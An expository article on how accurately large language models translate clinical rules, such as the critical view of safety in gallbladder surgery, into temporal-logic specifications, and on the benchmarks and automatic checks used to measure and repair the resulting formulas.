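# How reliably large language models write formal safety specifications for clinical procedures

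## How a clinical rule becomes a formula, and what can be wrong with it

A formal specification is a requirement written in a logic with exact meaning, so that a program can decide whether a sequence of events meets it. Engineers write such specifications for software and circuits. Hospitals have similar requirements: a surgeon must confirm the anatomy before cutting, a nurse must repeat a blood test within a set number of hours, a dose must stay under a maximum, and patients with a certain condition must not get a certain drug. Nearly all of these requirements are written in prose, in guidelines, protocols and checklists, and someone has to translate them into logic before a program can check them.

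Large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) can produce such a translation in seconds, but the formula can look right and still mean something different from the rule. Studies of how often this happens with clinical text mostly cover rules that don't involve time, such as dose limits. Most measurements on temporal logic, the family of logics for order and timing, come from outside medicine, so a good result in one area doesn't necessarily carry over to the other.

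### The kinds of rule in a workflow

A clinical workflow is a sequence of actions and decisions that staff follow in caring for a patient. It is often drawn as a flow chart. *Towards computerizing intensive care sedation guidelines* (Ongenae, De Backere and colleagues, 2010) is based on one such chart, Ghent University Hospital's protocol for sedating intensive care patients.

Some workflow rules set an order, such as confirming the anatomy before cutting. Others set a time window, a numerical range or an exclusion, as many clinical trial rules do. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Ensemble Logic for Integrative Representation of the Entirety of Clinical Trials*, describe a second laboratory test that must take place within seven days after the first dose (a time window). They also describe a breast cancer trial whose criteria included an age between 30 and 75 (a range), earlier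 chemotherapy, and no major cardiovascular condition (an exclusion). The kind of rule narrows the choice of logic.

### The logics

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, is a logic for the order of events. An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, meaning the recorded sequence of events or measurements. A trace has positions 0, 1, 2 and so on, and at each position some basic statements ("incision", "alarm") are true and the rest are false. LTL has the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), plus operators about what comes later. At a position i they mean the following:

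- X φ ("next"): there is a position i+1, and φ holds there.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds at i or at some later position.
- G φ ("always"): φ holds at i and at every later position.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds at some position j, which is i or later, and φ holds at every position from i up to but not including j.
- φ W ψ ("weak until"): either φ U ψ holds, or G φ does.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0. So G(alarm → F check) requires a check at or after every alarm, but it sets no limit on the delay between them.

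Pnueli's logic, LTL, describes traces that never end. This suits a web server better than an operation, whose record stops when the surgery does. LTL on finite traces keeps the same operators, but "eventually" now means before the record ends. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (Chiariello, Fionda and colleagues, 2024), which checks logs of business processes against rules in this logic, gives an example of how much a formula's meaning can change. On an infinite trace, GF φ means that φ keeps happening forever, but on a finite trace it means only that φ holds in the last state. Someone who writes GF count to require that the team keeps recounting the swabs has therefore required only that the last entry in the record is a swab count.

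Because the record ends, "next" also has two versions. In the last state, the ordinary or strong "next" is always false because no state follows, while the weak "next" is always true (*LTLf satisfiability checking*, 2014). Whether a formula can be true at all can also depend on whether traces are finite or infinite, so anyone checking this has to choose the kind of trace first. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) gives some formulas that only finite traces can satisfy and others that only infinite traces can.

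LTL has order but no clock. Bartocci and Lió (2016), in *Computational Modeling, Formal Analysis, and Tools for Systems Biology*, point out that it cannot require something to hold after two units of time and before three and a half. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time intervals and comparisons on measured quantities. With oxygen saturation in percent and time in minutes, the STL formula

G(SpO₂ < 90 → F[0,2] SpO₂ ≥ 90)

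requires every drop below 90 to be over within two minutes (the numbers are only for illustration). STL also has a second, quantitative reading, which yields a robustness value in place of a yes or no. Positive robustness means that the trace satisfies the formula, negative that it violates it, and the size is the margin. For the rule "saturation is always at least 90", a patient whose lowest reading was 93 has a robustness of +3, and a patient who fell to 88 has −2.

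Metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL with the same kind of time bounds, can require a second dose exactly 14 days after the first and a visit 7 days after that by nesting its operators: G(dose1 → F[14,14](dose2 ∧ F[7,7] visit)). Li and colleagues' claim that it cannot express this rule therefore seems too strong. Their claim is more convincing when the gap isn't known in advance, for example when the second interval has to be as long as the first one turned out to be.

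Many clinical rules need no temporal operators at all. For these, a writer can state plain constraints and hand them to a solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can all be true together. Z3, from Microsoft Research, is the solver that comes up most in this field. The breast cancer criteria become

30 ≤ age ≤ 75 ∧ chemotherapy ∧ ¬cardiovascular

Given one patient's values, the solver determines whether that patient qualifies. If the values are left open and a second rule admits only patients under 25, the solver finds that no possible patient meets both rules. The formula can still express the order of steps through arithmetic on time stamps, such as t_view < t_divide.

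Answer set programming (ASP) is a rule language in which a program's solutions are the sets of conclusions its rules allow. Each rule has a head and a body, and if everything in the body holds, so does the head:

```
eligible(P) :- prior_chemotherapy(P), not cardiovascular_disease(P).
```

The "not" in this line holds whenever the program cannot derive the statement, even if nothing shows the statement to be false. The program therefore treats a patient whose heart disease nobody entered as not having it. Whether that is acceptable depends on how complete the records are.

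### Formalising guidelines by hand

Medical informatics had this translation problem long before language models. Ongenae and colleagues list seven common formats for writing guidelines that a computer can run, including Arden Syntax, PROforma, GLIF and Asbru. Each Arden Syntax module covers a single decision, such as one alert. PROforma and GLIF represent a whole guideline as a network of tasks or steps. Clinical Quality Language, a later standard from the health-data organisation HL7, is used mostly for quality measures and decision rules over electronic records.

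Even with a format, the work was slow. Ongenae and colleagues report that software developers often lacked the medical knowledge, so every service needed a great deal of testing, and the clinicians who could have spotted the mistakes could not read the code. People who knew both fields were hard to find. The source charts tended to be ambiguous, simplified and incomplete. They left out definitions and the timing of events, and their conditions often did not name the parameter on which a decision depends.

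In *Lung Cancer Assistant*, Sesen, Peake and colleagues (2014) describe a prototype they built for the meetings at which specialists choose a patient's treatment. They extracted 84 treatment rules from four British, European and American guidelines. Terms such as "operable" and "suitable for concurrent radiotherapy" were open to interpretation, so the team relied on its clinicians' shared expertise to define them. The national audit database behind the system also lacked some of the concepts the guidelines use. For "operable", the team used two surrogates, the patient's performance status (a score from 0 to 4 for how well someone manages daily life) and the presence of cardiovascular disease. These stood in for the risk of death around the operation, cardiac capacity, lung function and quality of life afterwards.

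None of those rules involved time, because the framework had no temporal concepts. Even so, two careful teams could easily have written different formulas for "operable" without either making a mistake. This matters for judging language models, since a model's rule may differ from an expert's for the same reason.

People also get the logic wrong when the English is short and the subject is simple. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) asked students and researchers to translate sentences about panels of coloured lights into LTL. In the main student round, 47% of the answers were wrong, as were 28% of those from 29 researchers with some exposure to LTL. The most common error was a missing "always". A follow-up study, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues), included people from a 2023 symposium on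 finite-trace temporal logic, and about a third of the formulas they wrote were wrong. They were volunteers answering a quick survey, so the figure probably overstates how often they would err in their own work, but it is still a reason not to assume a formula is correct just because an expert wrote it.

Some of the answers counted as wrong were valid under another reading of the sentence. For "Blue will turn on", the 2022 team meant that the blue light is on now or later, while some students specified a switch from off to on.

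### One rule, four formulas

Bile duct injury is a well-known danger of keyhole gallbladder removal (laparoscopic cholecystectomy). The surgeon has to cut the cystic duct, which joins the gallbladder to the common bile duct. According to *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, most major bile duct injuries come from misidentifying the anatomy in this area, for instance by mistaking the common bile duct for the cystic duct and cutting it. The "critical view of safety" is a standard the surgeon meets before cutting. *When Critical View of Safety Fails* gives three criteria: the surgeon has cleared the fat from the hepatocystic triangle (the area between the liver, the cystic duct and the common hepatic duct), has exposed the lower third of the cystic plate behind the gallbladder, and sees only two structures entering the gallbladder.

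In a simplified form the rule is that the surgeon does not divide the cystic duct until the critical view is confirmed. Let *view* and *divide* be momentary events. *View* is true only at the moment of confirmation, and *divide* only at the moment of cutting. Suppose also, as is common in process checking, that each state of the trace contains exactly one event. The right formula is then

(¬divide) W view

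Chiariello and colleagues work with Declare, a language of ready-made rule patterns, and in Declare this pattern has the name Precedence. Here are three mistakes that look plausible at a glance:

- A: G(divide → F view)
- B: (¬divide) U view
- C: G(view → F divide)

And here is how all four formulas classify four operations, each of which begins with dissection and ends with closing the patient:

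| Course of the operation | (¬divide) W view | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| view, then divide | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| divide, then view | rejects | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| neither event; safely stopped | accepts | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| divide, no view at all | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts |

Formula A contains the right events but reverses their order. It accepts an operation in which the surgeon cuts first and confirms afterwards, which the rule exists to prevent. It also rejects a correct operation, because no new confirmation follows the cut, so checking A against one recording of a correct operation is enough to expose the error.

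B differs from the right formula by one letter. "Until" requires the view to happen eventually, so B flags an operation in which the surgeon never cuts because they never get the view, even though stopping there can be the right decision. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* describes a roadmap that the surgeon Steven Strasberg proposed in 2019. Under it, surgeons identify the anatomy securely if conditions permit, and otherwise recognise that conditions are too hazardous and finish with a bailout procedure. A surgeon who takes the bailout and leaves the duct alone violates B. The confusion behind B is common among people. In the 2022 survey by Greenman and colleagues, half of one student group and nine of eleven students in another misread "until" as "weak until", and anyone with that belief would naturally write B for this rule.

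C turns the permission into an obligation, so a surgeon who confirms the view must go on to divide. If the surgeon never confirms the view, C accepts the operation even if they divide anyway. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction, meaning that the trace satisfies the formula only because the "if" condition never occurs. C also rejects a fifth operation that the right formula accepts, in which the surgeon confirms the view but stops before dividing, for example because of unexpected bleeding.

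In *Factors Influencing the Achievement of the Critical View of Safety*, Alnoor, Obadiel and colleagues (2024) followed 97 of these operations in Yemen, and the surgeons achieved the critical view in 31. If we treat the other 66 as traces without a view event, B flags all of them and C passes all of them, whatever the surgeon did next. The right formula flags only those in which the surgeon divided the duct anyway.

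The verdicts also depend on what the symbols mean. Suppose *view* instead stays true from the moment of confirmation to the end of the record. The right formula and B classify the four operations as before. A now accepts the textbook operation, because "eventually" includes the present moment and the view still holds when the surgeon cuts. That recording therefore no longer reveals A's error, although A still accepts cutting first and looking later. C now rejects the textbook operation, because the view is still true while the surgeon is closing and no further division follows. These verdicts change even though the formulas do not, so a generated formula is hard to judge without definitions of its symbols.

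Recording raises a related difficulty. In ASP, following the approach of Chiariello and colleagues, one describes the ways in which a rule can fail:

```
fail :- happens(divide, T), not view_before(T).
view_before(T) :- happens(divide, T), happens(view, S), S < T.
```

The program reports a violation if the surgeon divides the duct at some time T and it cannot derive that the surgeon confirmed the view before then. But a surgeon can confirm the view silently, and if nobody logs it, the program reports a violation even though the operation went as it should.

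### Five senses of "correct"

People who call a generated formula correct may mean any of five things, and a test of one may not check the others at all.

The least demanding requirement is that the formula is well formed, meaning that it obeys the grammar of its logic and a program can read it. All four gallbladder formulas meet it. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues stress that this gives little protection, because a tool that builds a system from a well-formed but incorrect formula will build one that behaves as the formula specifies, even if nobody wanted that behaviour.

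A formula should also be satisfiable and not vacuous. It is satisfiable if at least one trace can meet it, which rules out contradictions such as G(¬divide) ∧ F divide. It is vacuous if traces meet it only because the event it restricts never occurs. This can happen when the formula and the log use different words. If the hospital's log records the event as "transect" and never as "divide", even the right formula passes every operation in the log. But A, B and C are all satisfiable, and each can be met non-vacuously by some operation, so automatic checks for contradiction and vacuity would not flag any of them.

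A formula should also be faithful, which means that it has the same meaning as its source text. Even the "right" formula here simplifies its source. Guideline Central's *Prevention of Bile Duct Injury During Cholecystectomy* suggests that surgeons pause to confirm the critical view "before clipping or transecting ductal or arterial structures". This covers the artery as well as the duct, and clipping as well as cutting, so *divide* would need a wider definition. The recommendation applies during laparoscopic surgery, which the formula leaves out. It is also a suggestion of best practice based on expert opinion, whereas the formula is a flat prohibition, and LTL has no operator for "we suggest". To find such differences, someone has to compare the rule with the text, as in the expert audit of 565 generated drug rules that supplies error rates for clinical text.

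A set of formulas can be incomplete even if every formula in it is faithful. The formula (¬divide) W view forbids dividing before the view is obtained but requires no action, so an operation in which the surgeon does nothing satisfies it. Strasberg's roadmap also includes recognising when conditions are too hazardous, so a specification without a rule for that is incomplete. It's not obvious how to write that rule, because it depends on the surgeon's judgement. Checking the generated rules one at a time won't reveal what is missing, so somebody has to go through the source text and check that each requirement has a formula.

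Last, a rule can be clinically wrong, and logic cannot show whether it is. The critical view has strong professional backing. According to the *safe cholecystectomy multi society practice guideline*, SAGES, a society of endoscopic surgeons, set up a task force in 2014 and ran a Delphi process, a structured poll of experts, on ways to reduce bile duct injuries. *Evidence-based surgery for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* reports that experts in a SAGES Delphi study rated obtaining the view as the most important element of a safe operation. The experimental evidence is thinner. The same review found only one randomised trial comparing the critical view with a less thorough dissection, and the critical view did better. *When Critical View of Safety Fails* reports no strong evidence that it is better than other methods of the same kind. Guideline Central calls the current evidence on pausing to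 confirm the view insufficient for a recommendation.

A formula can match its guideline exactly and still encode advice that a later trial overturns. Conversely, if a guideline contains an outdated dose limit and a model writes the current one without noting the change, the generated rule is unfaithful to the guideline but better for the patient. An examiner who compares the rule with the text will count an error, but might not after asking a pharmacologist.

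## Benchmarks that compare generated formulas with a known answer

Researchers measure how often language models write correct formulas by giving them sentences that already have a known correct formula and comparing the model's output with it. For temporal logic, most of the test sentences are robot commands, textbook exercises and artificial business rules. The closest to medicine is a corpus that includes requirements for medical devices, which are still quite different from rules for treating patients.

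*Automated Formalization of Biological Model Properties into Temporal Logics* (2023), an early three-page preprint, describes how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 translated properties of published biological models into LTL in one step, where older systems had needed several. None of these properties were clinical rules.

### How the scoring works

A benchmark item usually has an English sentence, a reference formula and a list that defines the symbols, such as *give* for "the nurse gives the antibiotic" and *check* for "the nurse checks for allergies". The model receives the sentence and the list and writes a formula, and a program compares that formula with the reference.

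Comparing the text of the two formulas would be easy, but it misjudges in both directions. Suppose the rule is that the nurse gives no antibiotic before the allergy check, and the reference is

(¬give) W check

A model might answer ((¬give) U check) ∨ G(¬give). This is correct because it spells out the definition of "weak until", but a text comparison would mark it wrong. Another model might answer (¬give) U check, which differs from the reference by one letter but requires an allergy check even for patients who never get the antibiotic. Formula B in the gallbladder example has the same error.

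A test of logical equivalence avoids both mistakes. A program looks for a trace that satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ, where φ is the generated formula and ψ is the reference, and then for one that satisfies ¬φ ∧ ψ. If neither exists, the two formulas accept the same traces. For the "until" answer, the second search finds a trace with no check and no antibiotic. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) runs this test with Spot, a library that converts each formula into an automaton and determines whether the automaton accepts any trace.

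Each half of the test is also informative on its own. If no trace satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ, the generated formula is at least as strict as the reference, and any extra strictness will cause false alarms. If no trace satisfies ¬φ ∧ ψ, the generated formula is at least as loose as the reference, and any extra looseness will cause missed violations. Researchers often call these two properties "soundness" and "completeness", but they disagree about which is which.

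Spot compares formulas over infinite traces, where GF φ (φ holds infinitely often) and FG φ (from some point on, φ always holds) are different requirements. On the finite record of an operation the two are equivalent, so Spot would reject a generated formula that matches the known answer on every such record.

Checking that each symbol is defined correctly is a bigger problem. *GinSign* (2025) distinguishes ordinary equivalence from a "grounded" version that also requires the right definition for each symbol. Under ordinary equivalence, "prop1 → F prop2" can earn full marks whatever prop1 stands for. According to *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and Simon, 2025), translation systems score almost perfectly on existing benchmarks partly because those benchmarks don't test the definitions. The paper's own benchmark does, but it covers search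 and rescue, traffic lights and a warehouse, so it has no clinical sentences either.

### Readable formulas with the wrong meaning

*Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* (Danso, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general-purpose models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of GPT-4o; Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, 1.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash; and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All seven are much less capable than the models of late 2026.

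The models had six tasks: identifying the basic statements in a sentence, judging whether a formula was well formed, translating sentences into LTL, translating sentences into LTL with past-time operators, judging whether a trace satisfied a formula, and producing traces that satisfied or violated one. None of the data sets was clinical. The main translation task used 306 items from *Little Tricky Logic*, the study in which students and researchers themselves made many mistakes, and 141 from textbooks and papers. The synthetic data consisted of 299 formulas sampled from a grammar, some of them malformed, and traces generated by the model checker NuSMV.

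The team also compared three kinds of prompt. The minimal one lists only the operators, while the detailed one adds a full grammar and explains what each operator means. The third defines a Python class for each operator and has the model build the formula as a nested Python object, which a program then converts into LTL. With this prompt, the model must specify what each "always" or "until" applies to.

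Averaged over all settings, nearly half of the generated formulas were well formed, and 24.37% were equivalent to the reference. The best result was 72.13%, from a Claude Sonnet model with the Python prompt. The best model with the detailed prompt reached 64.75%.

The 24% average is hard to interpret. According to the paper's method section, accuracy excludes formulas that NuSMV could not process, which would make 24% the share of processable formulas that were right. Elsewhere the paper describes it as a share of all predictions, which would mean that about half of the processable formulas were right. At best, then, about half of the formulas that NuSMV could process had the wrong meaning.

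The most common error was giving a temporal operator the wrong scope, so that it applied to too much or too little of the formula. Models also swapped "always" and "eventually", got the order of operations wrong, and misinterpreted phrases such as "after the last state in which x1 holds". They chose the right basic statements more often (57.2% overlap with the reference) than the right operators (36.7%). Only 18.7% of the formulas had exactly the same structure as the reference. If this figure and the 24.37% counted as correct are shares of the same total, comparing structure would have marked nearly a quarter of the correct answers wrong.

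Subtracting the equivalent formulas from the one-way results leaves about 10% that were too loose and 7% that were too strict. By Danso and colleagues' own definitions, the errors therefore lean slightly towards looseness, although they take the figures as a sign of over-specification. Looseness is the worse error in a safety rule because violations go unnoticed.

These models were also not good at judging whether a formula was well formed. With the detailed prompt, they accepted 14.71% of malformed formulas and rejected 49.82% of valid ones, in one case because the made-up name "wykepokyro" looked invalid. They were better at judging whether a trace satisfied a formula, especially in Python form, where they recognised 78% of satisfying traces and 81% of violating ones, up from 56% and 59% with the minimal prompt. That is still far too unreliable to replace a solver, which checks traces exactly.

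The past-tense results are relevant to medicine because clinical conditions often refer to earlier events ("has had chemotherapy", "has already confirmed the anatomy"). The strongest models translated 69–72% of the past-tense sentences correctly with the Python prompt and 59–63% with the text prompts.

Danso and colleagues then tested a newer model, Claude 4.5, on 56 security requirements about logins, sessions and access rights. Its best score, 59.38%, came after it revised its own first answers. That percentage matches 19 out of 32 but no whole number out of 56, so the score seems to leave out 24 requirements for which NuSMV could not compare the formulas. If those count as failures, the score drops to 34%.

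Quansah and Bonnah found a similar gap between form and meaning in their much larger corpus, which has over 200,000 requirements from thirteen fields, including aerospace, robotics and medical devices. They trained Flan-T5-XL, a small and fairly old language model, on pairs of sentences and formulas, then rewarded it for formulas that a program could read and that were neither contradictory nor true of every trace. 86% of its formulas passed those checks, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference, so more than half of all outputs passed the checks but had the wrong meaning. The rewards did help somewhat with meaning, since equivalence fell by over 30% in relative terms without them. The 28% is an average over all the fields, so it doesn't show how well the model does on medical devices specifically.

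### Translating Declare rules there and back

A benchmark needs reference formulas, which are slow to write. In *Are Large Language Models Fluent in Declarative Process Mining?* (2025), Fionda, Ielo and Ricca avoided this work by using a set of rules in Declare, a language of ready-made patterns for business processes. They had a model describe the rules in English and then translate its own description back into Declare. A program compared the result with the original rules.

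The benchmark's 180 sets of 5 to 20 rules each were built by picking patterns and activities at random and keeping only sets that at least one trace could satisfy. The paper mentions healthcare as a field where compliance with rules is essential, but none of the test rules came from healthcare.

They used five metrics:

- Constraint similarity is the number of rules the two sets share, divided by the number of distinct rules in both together. Two sets of five rules with four in common score 4/6, or 0.67.
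- Soundness is 1 if the regenerated set is at least as strict as the original, and 0 otherwise. (Danso and colleagues use this word for the opposite direction.)
- Completeness is 1 if it is at least as loose.
- Semantic equivalence is 1 if both hold.
- Trace similarity is the share of all possible traces, up to ten events long, on which the two sets give the same verdict.

Results varied widely across the ten models. GPT-4o had the highest medians and the most consistent results. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 also did well but varied more, while Mistral-Nemo and Llama 3.2 were among the weakest. Scores fell as the number of activities grew. Regenerated sets were more often sound than complete, so the typical error was a set that was too strict. Danso and colleagues' figures show a slight tendency toward the opposite error, which suggests that the direction of error depends on the task and the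 models, and that a hospital couldn't rely on errors going in either direction.

Most models did well on trace similarity even when they failed on equivalence. Fionda and colleagues take this to mean that the models captured most of the behaviour, but a formula with a serious error can still score highly. The antibiotic rule is again an example. In a process with four activities (the check, the antibiotic and two others), there are 1,398,100 possible traces of one to ten events. The formulas with "until" and "weak until" disagree only on the 2,046 traces with neither a check nor an antibiotic, so the wrong formula has a trace similarity of 99.85%. But on many wards most patients never get the antibiotic, and the wrong formula would flag all of those who had no allergy check. Its score is still high because the metric gives each possible trace the same weight, however common it is in practice.

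The round trip also makes the English easier to translate than in real life, because the prompt supplied standard wordings, such as "Every time $0 occurs, $1 must occur as well in the future", and the model only had to interpret its own sentences. If a model consistently confuses two patterns in both directions, the errors cancel out and it passes. However, the whole set of rules must be equivalent, so a single wrong rule out of twenty is usually enough to fail the test.

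### The latest scores

Some recent systems score far higher. English, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs*, present a system called GraFT. One language model, BERT, first marks which words in a sentence belong to which basic statement. A second, T5, then writes the formula symbol by symbol, and at each step GraFT allows only the symbols that the grammar permits at that point. If z_v is the model's score for symbol v and V is the set of permitted symbols, the probability of a permitted symbol is

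p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_{u∈V} exp(z_u)

and every other symbol has probability zero. At most 20 symbols remain at any step, out of a vocabulary of over 32,000, and the output is always well formed.

With 2,000 training examples, GraFT translated between 99.1% and 99.9% of the commands correctly in three collections of robot commands. When English and colleagues trained it on two collections and tested it on the third, accuracy fell to 63.2%, 41.1% or 21.2%, depending on which one they left out, although every formula was still grammatical.

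Repetition in the collections probably explains much of the drop. One has 2,130 sentences but only 39 distinct formulas, about 55 sentences per formula, and the other two are similar. When a system is trained on such a collection, its training data most likely includes the correct formula for a test sentence, paired with other wordings. None of these commands were clinical, and a system that hasn't been trained on hospital protocols should not be expected to score 99% on one.

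Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, provide scores for much newer models. They wanted a translator small enough to run on a robot, and built one that doesn't generate text at all. It chooses from fixed options instead, for example by asking which symbol belongs at each open place in a half-built formula. This too guarantees well-formed output. They compared it with other models on three benchmarks and tested equivalence with Spot:

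| Accuracy in % | Robot errands (678 items) | Nested formulas (1,992) | Mine rover (599) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 74.0 | 97.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 88.5 | 73.3 | 96.2 |
| Schön and colleagues' translator | 80.0 | 66.3 | 95.4 |
| Best small model with extra training | 80.1 | 52.2 | 83.6 |
| Best of 20 small models without it | 57.5 | 38.0 | 33.7 |

The errands are instructions to, for example, visit a street and then a house while avoiding a car park. The nested formulas refer to five colours and have structures that do not occur in the training data. The rover commands are paraphrases that a language model wrote, and again none of the three sets is clinical.

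Each of the two large models was run once, and a few errands contain typos or inconsistent names, so small differences mean little. The sentences and prompts also differed from those in Danso and colleagues' tests, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement since then is due to better models. But both large models did worst on the nested formulas, and the older models had trouble with nesting too.

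Even with the best of these scores, a person would still have to check the formulas, because no one can tell from the score which ones are wrong. Among the 84 rules of *Lung Cancer Assistant*, an accuracy of 97.2% would mean two or three wrong formulas on average, and 74% would mean about 22.

### What carries over to clinical text

The gap between writing a grammatical formula and writing one with the right meaning should carry over fully to clinical procedures. A grammar check uses only the formula, so it can't detect a disagreement with the source, whatever the source is about.

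Errors of scope are likely to carry over as well, and may get worse, because clinical rules pile up conditions and exceptions. Consider an invented example: "In adults with suspected sepsis and a lactate above 2, repeat the measurement within six hours unless the patient is receiving palliative care." With time in hours, one reasonable formula is

G((adult ∧ sepsis ∧ lactate > 2 ∧ ¬palliative) → F[0,6] repeat)

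A model could easily attach the exception to the action instead:

G((adult ∧ sepsis ∧ lactate > 2) → F[0,6] (repeat ∧ ¬palliative))

The second version contains the same symbols and numbers, but it flags every patient who meets the conditions and stays in palliative care throughout, whom the rule was meant to exempt. A model has fewer chances to make this mistake on benchmarks with short sentences. Danso and colleagues say the same of their own data and expect longer requirements to be harder.

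The LTL scores may understate how well models write rules that don't involve time, such as a maximum dose. Formulas for these rules don't use "always", so a model can't misplace it, although it can still misplace an "and" or an exception.

The scores are very weak evidence of how well a translator handles numerical limits. LTL has no numbers, so benchmark designers define symbols that stand for numerical conditions. The mine rover has a symbol *low_battery*, which is true when the charge is below 30%, and a ready-made symbol for each of three deadlines. A translator has to pick the right symbol but never writes "30%" itself. A high score on the rover is therefore no evidence that it can do what the sepsis rule requires, which is to write both the 2 and the 6, choose between > and ≥, and get the units right.

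These tests also lack implied context. Danso and colleagues used self-contained sentences, and robot commands are usually self-contained too. A clinical guideline, however, might put "Reduce the dose by half" under the heading "Severe renal impairment". A model given only that sentence could write a formula that is equivalent to the sentence's reference formula but halves every patient's dose.

Most of these tests supply the symbols for the formulas, whereas a hospital has to match the guideline's words to the names in its records. When Claude 4.5 had to choose its own symbols for the security requirements, its score fell from 53% to 47% without examples and from 59% to 40% with self-revision, but rose from 38% to 44% with three worked examples. The numbers of scored formulas were small and unequal, so these results only weakly suggest that choosing symbols is difficult. People also matched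 the model's symbols to the reference by hand before scoring, and an automatic system wouldn't have that help.

A clinical benchmark would need reference formulas that clinicians agree on. It is easy to agree on a formula for an instruction like "visit street 5", but a term like "operable" is open to interpretation, so testing whether a generated formula is equivalent to the reference would only measure agreement with the team that wrote the reference.

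## Automatic checking and repair

A hospital that asks a model for a new rule usually has no reference formula to compare the answer with, but some checks don't need one. A program can run these checks on each formula and, if a check fails, send the model the reason and ask for a new version. Researchers have tested this mostly on driving directions, chip designs and short sentences about letters such as a and b. One study uses biomedical text, but its sentences are observations about COVID-19, not rules for staff.

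### From parsing to inclusion

A parser checks only a formula's grammar, so it is worth having the program also look up each symbol in the list of definitions. Quansah and Bonnah found that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often used names that weren't on the list. Formulas A, B and C from the gallbladder example pass both tests.

A satisfiability check rules out contradictions, at least for the kind of trace (finite or infinite) that the solver assumes. A, B and C also pass this check.

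A weak vacuity check tests whether the formula is true of every trace, in which case it requires nothing. A strong one tests whether any trace satisfies the formula and also contains the situation it governs. For a rule about dividing the duct, that means testing whether φ ∧ F divide is satisfiable. Suppose a model writes G(divide → view), meaning that the view holds whenever the surgeon divides. In the gallbladder example, each state contains exactly one event, so no state contains both, and only operations without a division satisfy the formula. The formula passes the weak check because some traces violate it. It fails the strong check, but only if the solver is given the constraint that each state contains exactly one event. A, B and C pass even the strong check.

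A consistency check asks whether several rules can all hold together. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, give an example with three requirements: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. Their tool translated them as

G(request → F granted) ∧ G(¬granted) ∧ F request

and a solver called BLACK correctly found that no trace satisfies this. When they reworded the second requirement as "no request shall be granted", the model wrote G(¬request), which forbids the requests themselves. The solver again reported a contradiction. This time the conflict was between G(¬request) and F request, which pointed to the mistranslation. (Solvers can return such a small conflicting set, called an unsatisfiable core.)

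Without the third requirement, a trace with no requests would satisfy the other two in either version, and the solver would report no conflict. A hospital could strengthen its own consistency checks in the same way, by adding statements, such as F divide, that the situations in its rules arise.

The result can also depend on whether the solver checks finite or infinite traces. Suppose a model writes three rules for the same operation. One requires a view, another requires a later division after every view, and the third requires a later view after every division. An infinite trace can satisfy all three by alternating forever, but no finite trace can. A solver for finite traces would therefore report a conflict that a solver for infinite traces would miss. The conflict alone wouldn't show which of the three rules is wrong.

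The strongest of these checks, language inclusion, needs a trusted rule ψ. A new formula φ passes if ψ accepts every trace that φ accepts, which means that φ ∧ ¬ψ is unsatisfiable. This is half of the equivalence test that benchmarks use. If (¬divide) W view is the trusted rule, A fails, and the counterexample is an operation in which the surgeon divides first and confirms the view afterwards. C fails too, because it accepts a division with no view at all. B passes, because every trace that satisfies "until" also satisfies "weak until", but it is too strict. A monitor that used B would raise an alarm whenever a surgeon safely stopped without getting the view.

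| Check | A | B | C | G(¬divide) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the grammar | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Satisfiable | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Satisfiable together with F divide | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Included in (¬divide) W view | fails | passes | fails | passes |
| Equivalent to (¬divide) W view | fails | fails | fails | fails |

The formula in the last column forbids the division altogether. It passes the inclusion check because stricter formulas always do. Even a contradiction passes, since it accepts no traces and so none that the trusted rule rejects. An inclusion check therefore also needs satisfiability and vacuity checks.

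An equivalence check would catch B, but it requires a correct specification in advance. An inclusion check requires only a trusted rule, which can be much more general than the new one. For example, a hospital's pharmacists might have written and checked a maximum daily dose by hand. If a model then writes a detailed dosing protocol for frail patients, an inclusion check can prove that the protocol never permits more than that maximum, but not that it gives frail patients the right dose.

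### AutoSafeLTL

Li, Tian and Zhong (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, built their system, AutoSafeLTL, around an inclusion check. Its input is a task in English, a description of the surroundings, and one or more trusted safety rules in LTL, which they call base rules. The steps are these:

1. GPT-4 translates the task into LTL, describes that formula in English and translates the description into LTL again.
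2. A second use of the model, the "aligner", replaces the formula's symbols with the closest matches from the base rule. A program checks operators and brackets, and GPT-4 corrects any errors it finds.
3. Spot converts the formula and the base rule into automata, and a program called RABIT checks inclusion.
4. If inclusion fails, RABIT returns a counterexample, and an algorithm works out the sequence of states that leads to the violation.
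5. A third use of the model, the "critic", explains the violation and suggests a change. GPT-4 then revises the formula, and the process returns to step 2.

The check runs in the direction that safety requires. If ψ₁ to ψₙ are the base rules, the goal is

L(φ) ⊆ L(ψ₁) ∩ … ∩ L(ψₙ)

where L(φ) is the set of traces that satisfy φ. The new formula may be stricter than the base rules but never looser.

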